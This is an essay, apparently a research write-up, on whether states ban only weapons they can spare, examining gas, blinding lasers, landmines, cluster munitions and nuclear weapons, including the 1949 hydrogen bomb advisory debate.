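Price and Tannenwald's best example is the American war against Japan. Japanese soldiers dug themselves into caves and tunnels on the Pacific islands, and the Americans lost many men getting them out. Gas sinks into such places. The Americans tested gas on similar defences, and even the most cautious assessments concluded that it would work. Brigadier General Alden Waitt of the US Army called it "the most promising of all weapons for overcoming cave defenses". The United States still didn't use gas, although Price and Tannenwald say it had no reason to fear retaliation in kind from Japan.

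This is hard for Devereaux to explain. By his own account, gas should work against an army in caves, which is about as static as an army can be. He would answer that the Americans could win without gas. They did, but with losses that made their own officers look for something better.

General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, proposed using gas against the Japanese in 1945. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses his proposal to argue that a weapons taboo can lose its hold on individual leaders when it conflicts with another norm they care about. In Marshall's case, that norm may well have been a commander's duty to protect his own men. His proposal is good evidence that the army valued gas, and it counts against a taboo in the sense used here, because he was considering something a taboo should have made unthinkable.

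The Americans held back partly because President Roosevelt strongly opposed gas, and he died in April 1945. Price (1995), in *A Genealogy of the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, notes that Truman did not seem to share this feeling, and that racist propaganda about the Japanese had made the use of gas easier for the American public to accept. Price asks whether the United States might have used gas if the island campaign had lasted another year or two. There is also a problem with the claim about retaliation, because until Germany surrendered in May 1945, an American gas attack in the Pacific might have started gas warfare in Europe. The period in which Americans wanted gas and had nothing to fear from using it therefore lasted only months.

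Besides the Pacific war, Price and Tannenwald list Korea, the French wars in Indochina and Algeria, and Vietnam as wars in which one side could have used lethal gas without fear of retaliation in kind, but did not. Devereaux can explain some of these cases, since a strong army usually has better weapons available. Vietnam is harder for him to explain, because American firepower did not win the war and the enemy again used tunnels. The Americans did use tear gas and defoliants there, but they insisted that neither counted as chemical warfare, which shows that they cared about the distinction.

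### How stigma can make a weapon useless

Price's most important argument concerns gas between the wars. He reverses the realist explanation, arguing that condemnation came first and made gas useless.

Most weapons start out clumsy. Early tanks broke down constantly, but armies expected to use them again, so they went on improving them, trained crews and worked out how tanks and infantry should fight together. Price thinks that condemnation "forestalled" this normal development of gas. Politicians had little wish to spend money on a weapon they had promised not to use first, and officers had little reason to build a career around it. In a 1995 article, Price attributes the low priority of gas in Germany's budgets partly to the legal restraints. When war came in 1939, armies were unprepared to fight with gas, and commanders chose weapons they understood better instead.

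A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that in 1918 a ton of gas and a ton of explosives did an enemy equal harm, and that over the next 21 years armies improved their use of explosives by 3% a year but did not improve their use of gas. By 1939 explosives would be about 1.86 times as effective as gas. A staff officer would then be right to prefer explosives, but only because armies had neglected gas.

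Avoiding gas then strengthened the condemnation of it. When American senators discussed Iraq's use of gas decades later, one argument against gas was that even Hitler hadn't used it. In a blog post on the attacks in Syria, Price adds that gas never became the weapon of mass destruction people feared between the wars, partly because of the taboo.

Not everyone agrees that stigma caused the neglect. Gas was also hard to transport and depended on the weather. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro blames military culture, arguing that gas didn't suit the way armies liked to fight. Price and Tannenwald answer that officers resist most new weapons at first but nearly always use them eventually. They think that stigma turned an ordinary reluctance into a refusal. This seems plausible, but it is hard to test because no comparable army developed gas free of stigma.

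The Cold War is a better test, and it supports Devereaux. The United States and the Soviet Union stockpiled chemical weapons and kept developing them for decades, so condemnation didn't stop the research. Yet neither found a convincing use for gas against the other. President Nixon renounced its first use in 1969. Devereaux argues that Soviet planners also lost interest as the Cold War wound down, although tension with the West had reached one of its peaks in 1983. Stigma also can't explain why protection was so cheap, since the Allies improvised masks within weeks of Ypres, when both sides were trying as hard as they could to make gas work.

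Both effects were probably at work. Condemnation helps explain why armies were unready for gas in 1939, but the decades of weapons development that followed suggest that gas also had faults more money couldn't fix.

### Germany's nerve agents and Iraq's gas

Devereaux predicts that gas would return if someone invented an agent that defeated existing protection. Germany had something close to such an agent in the Second World War. In the 1930s its chemists discovered tabun and sarin, nerve agents that can kill through the skin, so a mask alone is not enough. The Allies had nothing like them. Germany produced thousands of tons of tabun but never used it in battle.

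Price thinks Germany held back its nerve agents mainly for fear of retaliation. Hitler had no scruples about gas, since his regime used it in its death camps. Price also mentions a claim that Hitler ordered gas attacks late in the war and that his generals refused because they thought it was madness. The Germans seem not to have known how far ahead they were, and to have assumed that the Allies had similar agents. If they feared retaliation with such agents, they did not think them useless.

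Price and Tannenwald ask why fear of retaliation prevented the use of gas but not the firebombing of cities or submarine attacks on merchant ships, which also invited retaliation. They argue that condemnation had already marked the use of gas as a line that mattered. That may be part of the explanation, but by 1944 Allied bombers could reach German cities far more easily than German bombers could reach British ones, so Germany also had good military reasons not to start a gas war.

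Iraq did use gas against Iran in their 1980–88 war. According to Devereaux, Iraq's attempt at a fast-moving campaign failed, and its army then used gas to stop massed Iranian attacks and later to clear ground for its own. Iranian troops had poor protection against gas, and some units didn't even have enough rifles. Devereaux takes this as support for his argument, since two weak armies were fighting a static war. It is also evidence that gas was valuable to a government in trouble.

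It is uncertain how much Iraq achieved by using gas against Iran. A table by Scientists for Global Responsibility, a British campaign group, gives about 100,000 Iranian casualties and 20,000 deaths. It puts a question mark beside each figure and draws partly on Wikipedia. A death rate of 20% would be far above the rate among gas casualties in the First World War, so there is little reason to trust these figures. Even accurate figures wouldn't show whether gas changed the course of the war.

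The stigma didn't stop Iraq from using gas, but it did affect how Iraq behaved. Iraq denied its use until the last year of the war, and then said that it accepted the general rule against gas but had a right to defend its territory. It didn't argue, as Germany had in 1915, that gas was no crueller than shells. Other governments did little in response. Price says the Reagan administration played the matter down, and he and Tannenwald argue that condemnation had always been weaker when gas was used outside the "civilized" world. Italy had used gas on Ethiopians in 1935–36 and claimed that Ethiopia did not deserve to count as a civilised nation. Because gas was valuable to Iraq and condemnation did it little harm, the two-state example would predict that Iraq would use gas.

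### What the case supports

The usefulness of gas had changed by 1993, when governments agreed to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which forbids making or possessing it. Devereaux thinks the great powers were happy to give it up because they no longer needed it and could then enforce the ban on weaker states. Price partly agrees. He describes how people first feared gas as a weapon of the powerful, then came to associate it with the weak, as a "poor man's atomic bomb" that the great powers didn't want others to have. Several Arab governments refused to join the Convention because Israel was keeping its nuclear weapons.

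The 1993 ban therefore fits the mildest version of the uselessness claim, that useless weapons are easier to ban. It also fits the strict version, that states ban only useless weapons, if one ignores how gas became so unattractive. The Geneva Protocol fits less well. Armies still thought gas was useful in 1925, though governments gave up only the right to use it first, and that restriction applied equally to their rivals. The best evidence against the strict version comes from the war in the Pacific, where American officers wanted to use gas and their government refused, even though it was not a party to the Protocol. But the president's personal opposition had a lot to do with that refusal, and the war ended before anyone could see whether the restraint would last.

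The ban on gas is almost no evidence for or against the decisive version of the claim, that states can't ban weapons capable of bringing victory or dominance. Haig hoped for decisive results in 1915, but by the time governments signed a lasting ban, few people responsible for the decision thought gas could win a war by itself. Price's argument about neglect doesn't help much either, because condemnation can make a weapon useless only if armies stop working on it, and they are least likely to stop when they believe it will decide the next war.

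## Did armies give up only the lasers, mines and cluster bombs they could spare?

In October 1995 a conference in Vienna banned laser weapons designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. More than a hundred countries signed a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997, and a similar number agreed in 2008 to ban cluster munitions, which open in the air and scatter small bombs over a wide area. No army's plans depended on blinding lasers, but many armies had relied on mines and cluster munitions for decades. If armies give up only weapons they can spare, the laser ban should have been easy and the other two should have failed wherever armies still wanted the weapons.

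### The laser programmes

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to targets, and later used them to guide bombs. A strong enough beam can burn the retina, and binoculars make the injury worse by concentrating the light. Human Rights Watch (1995), a campaign group, published details of ten American programmes to build lasers that could damage eyes, five of them still active at the time. American army studies in the early 1980s had described such weapons as "highly effective force multipliers", meaning they would let the same number of soldiers achieve more.

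The most advanced American design, the Laser Countermeasure System, weighed 42 pounds and was mounted on a rifle. Its official purpose was to find and disrupt enemy sights and sensors, but the army acknowledged that it might permanently blind a soldier looking through binoculars within 1,000 metres. Confidential American sources told Human Rights Watch that Russia, China, France, Britain and Israel had programmes too.

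Britain had already put a laser for dazzling pilots on its warships. McCall (1997) writes in *Blinded by the Light* that the first clear wartime use of a blinding laser was in the Falklands in 1982. He suggests that the laser may have caused several Argentine casualties, but also cites a British defence spokesman who said there was no evidence that the navy used it there.

### From American resistance to Protocol IV

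Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding lasers in 1973, according to *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons* (Arkin, 1995). It tried again with Switzerland at a Red Cross conference in 1986. The ICRC then held four meetings of experts on the subject. In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996), Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, recalls that a few interested governments objected in 1986, while most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction.

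Opponents of a ban on blinding lasers argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill him. Human Rights Watch replied that armies would use the lasers alongside lethal weapons, so a blinded soldier would be easier to kill. The American government also objected that a soldier who accidentally blinded someone with a laser rangefinder might face a war crimes charge. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban and only the United States opposed a ban of any kind. Its delegate, Michael Matheson, said that the difficulties for legitimate lasers outweighed "any arguable humanitarian benefits".

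American policy changed within months. That spring the Chinese company Norinco offered a portable laser at an arms fair and advertised in a leaflet that it would injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. Doswald-Beck thinks this helped the campaign, because governments could no longer treat the weapon as a distant prospect. Human Rights Watch published its findings in May, and in July 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry. On 31 August the army signed a production contract for its laser rifle. The next day Perry announced that the United States would prohibit lasers designed to blind permanently and would support negotiations for a ban. His deputy ordered the rifle programme to stop on 5 October, and the conference adopted the ban eight days later.

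The ban on blinding lasers is Protocol IV to a 1980 convention on especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons. It forbids states to use, or transfer to anyone, lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness in people looking with the naked eye or through ordinary glasses, even if the lasers have other combat functions. States must also take feasible precautions to avoid blinding people with other lasers.

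The protocol does not forbid states to make or store blinding lasers. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification, and the chairman agreed that the inspections would have to be intrusive. Negotiators avoided this problem, which Coe and Vaynman describe, by regulating use and transfer.

The protocol also permits incidental blinding by lawful lasers, including those aimed at optical equipment. A laser fired at someone holding binoculars can destroy the person's sight without damaging the binoculars. Doswald-Beck argues that such an attack would be deliberate and could not count as incidental. Arkin reports that campaigners thought the exemption made the ban almost worthless. Peters (1996), in *Blinding Laser Weapons*, describes an even looser reading by an American army lawyer, who claimed that governments had meant to ban only the mass blinding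 of soldiers. Perry rejected that reading.

The ban changed what the United States built. Human Rights Watch's *HRW Questions US Laser Programs* (1998) credits the Pentagon with cancelling several blinding laser programmes, but warns that armies could deliberately blind people with "dazzlers", lasers meant to impair sight temporarily. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Optical warfare*, the surviving programmes were defined strictly as countermeasures against electronic equipment.

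### How much were the lasers worth?

Charli Carpenter, a political scientist, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that blinding lasers had "considerable military utility" and that governments banned them anyway. She gives little evidence for their utility, but the army's plans partly support her. It wanted about 2,500 of the rifles, in a programme that Peters puts at $275 million and Arkin at $250 million. By 1992 the army, the marines and the special operations command had all written formal requirements for small laser weapons. The army also signed a production contract the day before Perry's announcement, which suggests it still wanted the weapon.

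The evidence that the army could spare these weapons is at least as strong. Peters cites estimates that the United States had spent more than $400 million on them by 1995 without fully fielding one. They worked only along a direct line of sight, and the army had not yet developed tactics for the rifle it was about to buy. Human Rights Watch found considerable scepticism inside the American military about the weapons' cost, weight and reliability. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said there were "no ascertainable military requirements" for blinding. Lodal's remark deserves less weight because he was defending a decision his department had already made, and Human Rights Watch also had a reason to play down the weapons' value. But General John Shalikashvili, the country's most senior officer, had agreed to the new policy.

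The Pentagon also had a selfish reason to want a ban. A Marine Corps paper warned that enemies with lasers could stop marines from using binoculars and other sights, and a Pentagon plan named Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria as countries believed to be interested in converting commercial lasers into weapons. An army with more night-vision equipment and better gunsights has more to lose if everyone has laser weapons. Perry's spokesman said one reason for cancelling the rifle was the hope of stopping these weapons from spreading.

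The United States therefore gave up a weapon that some of its officers valued, but it kept the rangefinders and guidance lasers that Perry called "absolutely vital" and may have gained overall. This is weak evidence against the strict version of the uselessness claim, but not against Royse's narrower one, since the country was probably no worse off.

### Banning weapons before they are used

Campaigners against a new weapon have no victims to show, so the ICRC compared lasers with gas. Its 1994 brochure, *Blinding Weapons: Gas 1918...Lasers 1990s?*, had soldiers blinded in the First World War on the cover. Price calls this tactic "grafting", because it attaches a new prohibition to one that people already accept.

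A weapon is also easier to ban early, when fewer officers and firms depend on it. But nobody knows yet how useful it will be, and a government's guess can push that government towards a ban or away from one. Early attempts to restrict explosive bullets, bombs dropped from the air and blinding lasers show both effects.

Explosive bullets were originally meant for blowing up ammunition wagons. By 1867 they could also explode inside a human body, and the Russian government offered to renounce them if others did the same. Nineteen states agreed in the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. The bullets had some military use, and Russia may have wanted to stop its rivals from adopting them. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for its small army, insisted that the declaration apply only to wars between its parties, so it could still use the bullets in its colonies.

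In the 1890s Britain began making the dum-dum, a bullet that expands in the body, after its soldiers complained that their new rifle left wounds too small to stop an attacker. At the Hague conference of 1899, other governments supported banning the bullet partly because they expected the ban to hurt mainly Britain. Britain refused at first but accepted the ban in 1907 to protect its reputation, although some of its officers still wanted the bullet.

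Royse counted expanding bullets among the weapons that states could easily spare. But Britain thought the bullet useful, argued for it in public and then gave it up largely because of stigma. The sacrifice was limited, because the 1899 declaration, like the one on gas, bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and a better bullet would not have decided a war between great powers.

Britain changed its position on air power. In 1899 Lord Wolseley, the head of its army, hoped that superior weapons would make up for a lack of soldiers, and Britain refused to ratify the five-year ban on dropping bombs from balloons. By 1907 it feared that aircraft would threaten its naval supremacy, and it supported renewing the ban. France, Germany and Italy, which were ahead in aviation, opposed renewal. The expected power of aircraft made Britain want a ban and the other three resist it. That is consistent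 with realism, but it means high military value doesn't turn every government against a ban.

Early rules can also matter after they fail. In 1923 a commission of lawyers drafted rules on air warfare that no government ratified, but the League of Nations cited them when it condemned the bombing of Spain and China in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated them as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings. States agreed on detailed rules for attacks from the air only in 1977, after bombers had destroyed cities across Europe and Asia. A rule that becomes effective only after decades of failure would be little help against superintelligence, which campaigners want to stop before anyone builds it.

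### Arguing that mines don't work

An anti-personnel mine explodes when anyone, soldier or child, steps on it or comes close. Campaigners against mines in the 1990s pointed to many thousands of victims, but they also tried to show that mines were of little military use. The ICRC commissioned a retired British officer, Patrick Blagden, to study how armies had used mines in 26 conflicts since 1940. His report, *Anti-personnel Landmines: Friend or Foe?* (1996), concluded that mines had rarely if ever had a major effect on the outcome of a war, and that minefields were expensive and dangerous to lay properly. Dozens of serving and retired officers endorsed its findings. That year, fifteen retired American generals and admirals, including Norman Schwarzkopf, who had commanded the coalition against Iraq in 1991, signed an open letter calling a ban humane and "militarily responsible".

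Campaigners did the same with cluster munitions. In 2000 the British group Landmine Action published a study by Rae McGrath, a mine-clearance specialist. According to its subtitle, the study covered the weapons' military effectiveness as well as their effect on civilians.

These studies suggest that campaigners accepted part of the realist argument. If they had thought horror was enough to persuade governments, they would have had little reason to pay for research on military tactics. But the law of war may also explain the research. It forbids weapons that cause *unnecessary* suffering, so anyone making a legal case against a weapon has to discuss what armies gain from it. Campaigners also needed to answer defence ministries in terms that ministers would take seriously. The research shows that campaigners expected governments to care about usefulness, but it doesn't show that nothing else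 mattered.

Some military lawyers thought the campaigners were wrong. *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, a guest post on the law and security website Just Security, argues that modern "smart" mines switch themselves off after a set time and let a small force do more. An army could use them to close an airfield temporarily, when it might otherwise have to destroy the runway. The post also quotes the American defence department, which called cluster munitions "legitimate weapons with clear military utility" and said that giving them up completely would be unacceptable. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of both treaties.

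This is roughly what realists would expect, although the stigma had some effect on countries outside the treaties. The United States almost entirely stopped using anti-personnel mines after the 1991 Gulf War, but it supplied Ukraine with cluster munitions in 2023 and anti-personnel mines in 2024.

The countries that did join fit the strict version of the claim less well. Britain wanted to keep two types of cluster munition during the negotiations, but agreed in May 2008 to give up every type. Finland stayed out of the mine treaty for more than a decade because its army considered mines important for defending a long border with Russia. It joined in 2012 even though Russia, its most dangerous neighbour, had not. It destroyed more than a million mines and paid for other weapons to replace them. Finland's decision is a fairly clear case of a state giving up a weapon it valued and accepting some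 disadvantage, which Royse said no power had done.

### The withdrawals

Finland's restraint on mines lasted thirteen years. Russia launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and the following year dense Russian minefields helped stop a Ukrainian counteroffensive. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine treaty. They said the threat to countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown sharply since they joined, and that their forces needed more freedom to choose their weapons. Finland announced two weeks later that it also planned to leave, and its parliament approved withdrawal in June by 157 votes to 18.

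| Country | Joined the mine treaty | Gave formal notice | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the cluster munitions treaty. Its parliament voted to do so in July 2024, and the withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025. The government argued that a country preparing to defend itself against Russia, which uses cluster munitions, should not rule out an effective weapon. Estonia, Latvia, Finland and Poland had never joined that treaty.

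All five withdrawals from the mine treaty are now in force, leaving it with about 160 members. Officials in Finland and Lithuania told Reuters in July 2025 that they expected their countries to start producing mines in 2026. Under the treaty, if a country is at war when its six months' notice runs out, its withdrawal takes effect only after the war ends. Rather than withdraw, Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending its obligations. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members objected.

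The wartime clause is meant to make the ban hold when armies are most tempted to break it. It also gives a threatened country a reason to leave while it is still at peace, because the clause would keep it bound during a war. Some of the haste to leave in 2025 may therefore have come from the treaty's design, as well as from any change of mind about mines.

### Did the mines become more valuable?

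Finland's army had valued mines before 2012, and the fighting in Ukraine had shown what they could do, so we don't have to infer that mines had become more valuable from the fact that five countries wanted them back, which would be circular. The more important change was probably that these countries saw more danger. Russia never joined the treaty, so in the earlier two-state example the chance that the rival would abstain was close to zero all along, and a state would build whenever L was greater than S. Finland gave up its mines when a Russian attack seemed unlikely and the expected loss, L, looked small. Once an attack seemed plausible, the same stigma no longer outweighed the expected loss.

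The stigma, S, may have fallen as well. Four governments announced their decision to leave the treaty together, which spread the blame, and Finland could then follow without being alone. Norway also borders Russia but decided to stay. Its foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, warned that weakening the commitment would reduce the stigma and make it easier for others to use mines. Norway had led the campaign against cluster munitions and hosted the negotiations that produced the mine treaty, so its choice suggests that a country's view of itself matters. But its border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, while Finland's is more than 1,300 kilometres long, so they did not face quite the same danger.

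Constructivists can point out that the governments leaving the mine ban treaty gave notice, explained themselves and promised to protect civilians, which they would have had little reason to do if the norm had disappeared. But governments can feel obliged to justify a weapon and still build it. The ban on mines was never a taboo in the sense used here, because five parliaments openly debated leaving the treaty and approved withdrawal by large majorities.

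## Do nuclear weapons refute the claim or support it?

Japan surrendered six days after the United States dropped its second atomic bomb. Historians still argue about how much the bombs contributed, but many governments concluded that this weapon could settle a war. Nuclear weapons are therefore the main evidence on the claim that states can't ban decisive weapons. The evidence is mixed, because no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but nine states still have them.

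### Building, possessing and using

People can condemn a state for building a weapon, possessing it or using it, and giving up some of these would weaken a state much more than giving up others. A government that promises not to use its nuclear weapons first can still deter with them, so it keeps most of their value. It loses that protection if it gives up its arsenal, and if it refuses to build a new weapon at all, it may have to face a rival who has it. A stigma on use is also the easiest to enforce, since nobody can hide a nuclear explosion over a city.

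Restraint in using a weapon is weaker evidence against the uselessness claim than restraint in building or possessing it. The same was true of gas under the Geneva Protocol, which banned its use but not its production or possession.

### Why nobody has used one since 1945

Nina Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, argues that stigma explains much of why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945. She calls the usual explanation, that each side is deterred by fear of the other's retaliation, wrong or incomplete. When the Korean War began in 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps five. The Americans used none, even after Chinese troops drove them out of North Korea. In a later book with the same title, Tannenwald adds that deterrence doesn't explain why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons.

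Countries without nuclear weapons have also attacked countries that had them. Paul (1995), in *Nuclear Taboo and War Initiation*, lists China in Korea; North Vietnam; Egypt and Syria against Israel in 1973; Argentina in the Falklands; and Iraq in 1991. These governments presumably didn't expect a nuclear response. But Argentina wanted remote islands and Egypt wanted back land it had lost, so they might have expected restraint from any sensible enemy, even without a taboo.

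Tannenwald's 2005 article *Stigmatizing the Bomb* attributes the nuclear taboo to a worldwide protest movement, Cold War politics and the efforts of states without nuclear weapons. If she is right, protesters and weaker governments helped stigmatise the most powerful weapon of the most powerful states. Realists would not expect that, because they think norms spread mainly when great powers promote them.

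Several other explanations don't require a taboo. The Soviet Union could threaten America's allies long before it could reach American cities. Bombs were also scarce in 1950, and American planners wanted to save them for a war in Europe. They also worried that if a bomb failed to stop troops scattered through mountains, it would no longer deter anyone. In 1966 a group of scientists advising the Pentagon concluded that nuclear weapons would achieve little in Vietnam, and that American bases would make better targets if the other side acquired some. This reasoning applies the uselessness claim to particular wars. Tannenwald also describes a rationalist account, in which states follow a convention against nuclear use simply because nobody can defend against these weapons.

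In a 2009 book, T. V. Paul argues that leaders held back from using nuclear weapons partly because doing so would damage their country's reputation and set a dangerous precedent. He calls this restraint a "tradition" rather than a taboo because nuclear states still make plans to use the weapons, which he thinks they wouldn't do if there were a real taboo.

His word fits the early Cold War better. *Nuclear Shibboleths* (*International Organization*, 2024) recalls that the Eisenhower administration seriously considered using atomic weapons to end the Korean War. It also describes how, during the 1961 Berlin crisis, advisers gave President Kennedy a plan whose last phase was general nuclear war. In March 1953 Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the "tabu" surrounding atomic weapons. They evidently thought the inhibition was real but that they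 could get rid of it. The public's inhibition may be no stronger, since most Americans in a 2017 survey experiment by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino approved of a hypothetical nuclear strike on an Iranian city to spare American soldiers.

Eisenhower's complaint is hard to explain if only military calculation held him back, so non-use is modest evidence against the strict version of the uselessness claim. It provides little evidence about the decisive version, because all these governments kept the weapon.

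### Two classes of state

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divides its members into two classes. The five that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep their weapons, and the rest promised never to acquire any. In return, the treaty offers help with civilian nuclear energy and commits its members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Four other countries have nuclear weapons: India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

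More than half a century later, the five still have nuclear weapons, and the nine nuclear states own about 12,000 warheads. The treaty has helped to make new nuclear states look illegitimate, as sanctions on North Korea show, but it attached little stigma to the old ones and may even have given them some respectability.

Many governments without nuclear weapons found this unfair, and 122 of them adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. It forbids members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use the weapons. No nuclear-armed state has joined. An analysis published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, compares the treaty with the Geneva Protocol, which helped prepare the way for the later bans on biological and chemical weapons. But the great powers accepted the chemical ban once they had little use for gas, so the comparison offers only limited encouragement for a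 nuclear ban.

The United States did worry about the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. In a leaked memo of October 2016, it warned its NATO allies that a ban could have "wide-ranging" effects on its security relationships, which suggests it thought stigma could do harm. But it mainly feared that allies might refuse to host or support American weapons, and no NATO ally has so far joined the treaty.

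### States that gave them up

South Africa is the only country that has built nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had six when President F. W. de Klerk ended the programme in 1989. Engineers dismantled the bombs, the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993. He said the danger had passed because Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet Union was in decline. South Africa also wanted to end its isolation, which was largely a punishment for apartheid. Some observers suspect the white government didn't want to leave the bombs to a black one.

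Sweden worked towards a nuclear bomb after 1945, and its supreme commander publicly argued for one in 1954. Women in the governing Social Democratic party campaigned against it, and public support fell. But the bomb would have taken money from the air force, and many Swedes assumed the United States would protect them in a war anyway. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Moral opposition probably mattered more in Sweden than in South Africa, but its effect is hard to separate from that of cost, because the delay that campaigners won gave the armed forces time to change their minds about the bomb.

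After the Soviet Union collapsed, Ukraine gave up about 1,900 long-range warheads left on its territory. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine couldn't readily have used the warheads. In exchange for giving them up, Ukraine received promises to respect its borders. Russia broke its promise in 2014 and again in 2022.

None of these governments thought it was giving up the means to dominate its rivals. Their decisions show that a state will sometimes renounce a valuable weapon when it feels safe or expects others to protect it. This refutes the strict version of the claim more clearly than the version about decisive advantage.

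### The Baruch Plan

Attempts to stop the *building* of nuclear weapons began almost at once. In January 1946 the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for eliminating atomic weapons from national arsenals. That June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to do this. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in making nuclear material, from mining uranium to running reactors. It would inspect all countries, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for cheating. Once these controls were working, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had.

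The Soviet Union proposed the opposite order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then agree on controls. It also objected to losing the veto and to such intrusive inspection. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan never took effect.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union was ready to make the first concession. Truman told Baruch privately that the United States should not throw away its gun until it was sure that others couldn't arm. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb, and under Baruch's plan he would have had to admit inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspection and the decisive version of the uselessness claim both fit this well. Almost everyone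 condemned the atomic bomb in 1946, but neither government would let the other be the only one to have it.

### The committee's advice on the hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about three years earlier than the Americans had expected. Some American scientists, led by Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, then called for a crash programme to build a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb or "Super". A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to set off the fusion of deuterium, a form of hydrogen.

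In 1944, a government committee already thought such bombs might let an enemy strike a decisive blow in a single day before declaring war, as quoted in *In Any Light*, a history of the decision (Galison and Bernstein 1989). No leading scientist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory objected to the research at the time. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran wartime science in Washington, were uneasy and hoped the prospect of a hydrogen bomb would persuade President Roosevelt to seek international control.

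In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked its scientific advisers what to do. The report of the General Advisory Committee (1949) came from eight people, including Conant, its chairman J. Robert Oppenheimer, and the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi. They thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. Deuterium was cheap and a designer could keep adding more, so the size of the explosion was limited only by what a plane or ship could carry. All eight opposed an all-out effort to build the bomb.

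They were not against nuclear weapons in general. The same report recommended studying how to produce more fissionable material and urged more work on atomic bombs for the battlefield. They were trying to stigmatise the hydrogen bomb while improving the atomic bomb, so they had to explain why the hydrogen bomb was different.

The committee's main objection was moral. An atomic bomb could hit a military target, but the committee thought a bomb that devastated hundreds of square miles was useful mainly for killing civilians. The six-member majority, which included Oppenheimer and Conant, warned that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that the fallout from a few of them might harm the whole world. They believed it "should never be produced", whatever the Soviet Union did.

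The majority also had strategic reasons. They thought the bomb might not work, and that the Soviet Union might not have one within ten years. Building it would not deter the Soviets from trying to build one. If they did attack with hydrogen bombs, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of atomic bombs. The world would see the weapon as a threat to the human race and would think worse of the country that owned it. By refusing to build it, the United States could set an example and put some limit on total war.

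Fermi and Rabi used stronger language, calling the hydrogen bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed a weaker commitment. They wanted the president to declare that it was wrong to begin a programme to develop the bomb and to invite other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge didn't need inspectors because a hydrogen bomb required a full-scale test, which other countries would very probably detect, and atomic bombs would be enough to punish a country that broke the pledge. Fermi said at a hearing in 1954 that he had wanted "to outlaw the thing before it was born" (Polenberg, 2002, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*).

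Galison and Bernstein note that the two groups never argued out their disagreement. The majority implied that the United States would be safe without the hydrogen bomb even if the Soviet Union had it. Fermi and Rabi made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint, but didn't explain why America would need the hydrogen bomb if atomic bombs were an adequate reply. Several members had also supported slower work on it since 1947. On 21 October Oppenheimer thought it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, but nine days later he signed the majority's statement, largely under Conant's influence. That statement was also less absolute than it sounded. In 1954 testimony quoted in Time's *The Oppenheimer Case*, he said the committee had told the commission that the committee's opposition could not be unqualified and permanent.

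### How useful did they think it was?

The opponents argued partly that the hydrogen bomb wasn't worth having. Lee DuBridge, one of the majority, worked this out in December 1949. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so 1,000 times the energy destroys only about 100 times the area. Few targets were that large, and he thought thirty atomic bombs would do as well against a realistic target. Each hydrogen bomb would use material that could have made about eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that it would be only two or three times cheaper for the area destroyed.

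Senator Brien McMahon attacked this argument in a letter, *Chairman of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (McMahon) to President Truman*. He argued that if the hydrogen bomb added so little to the existing arsenal, there was no reason to single it out for condemnation, and if it was wholly new, it must have decisive military value. By his figures, one hydrogen bomb could do the work of 143 atomic bombs, freeing atomic bombs to destroy the airfields from which an enemy might strike back.

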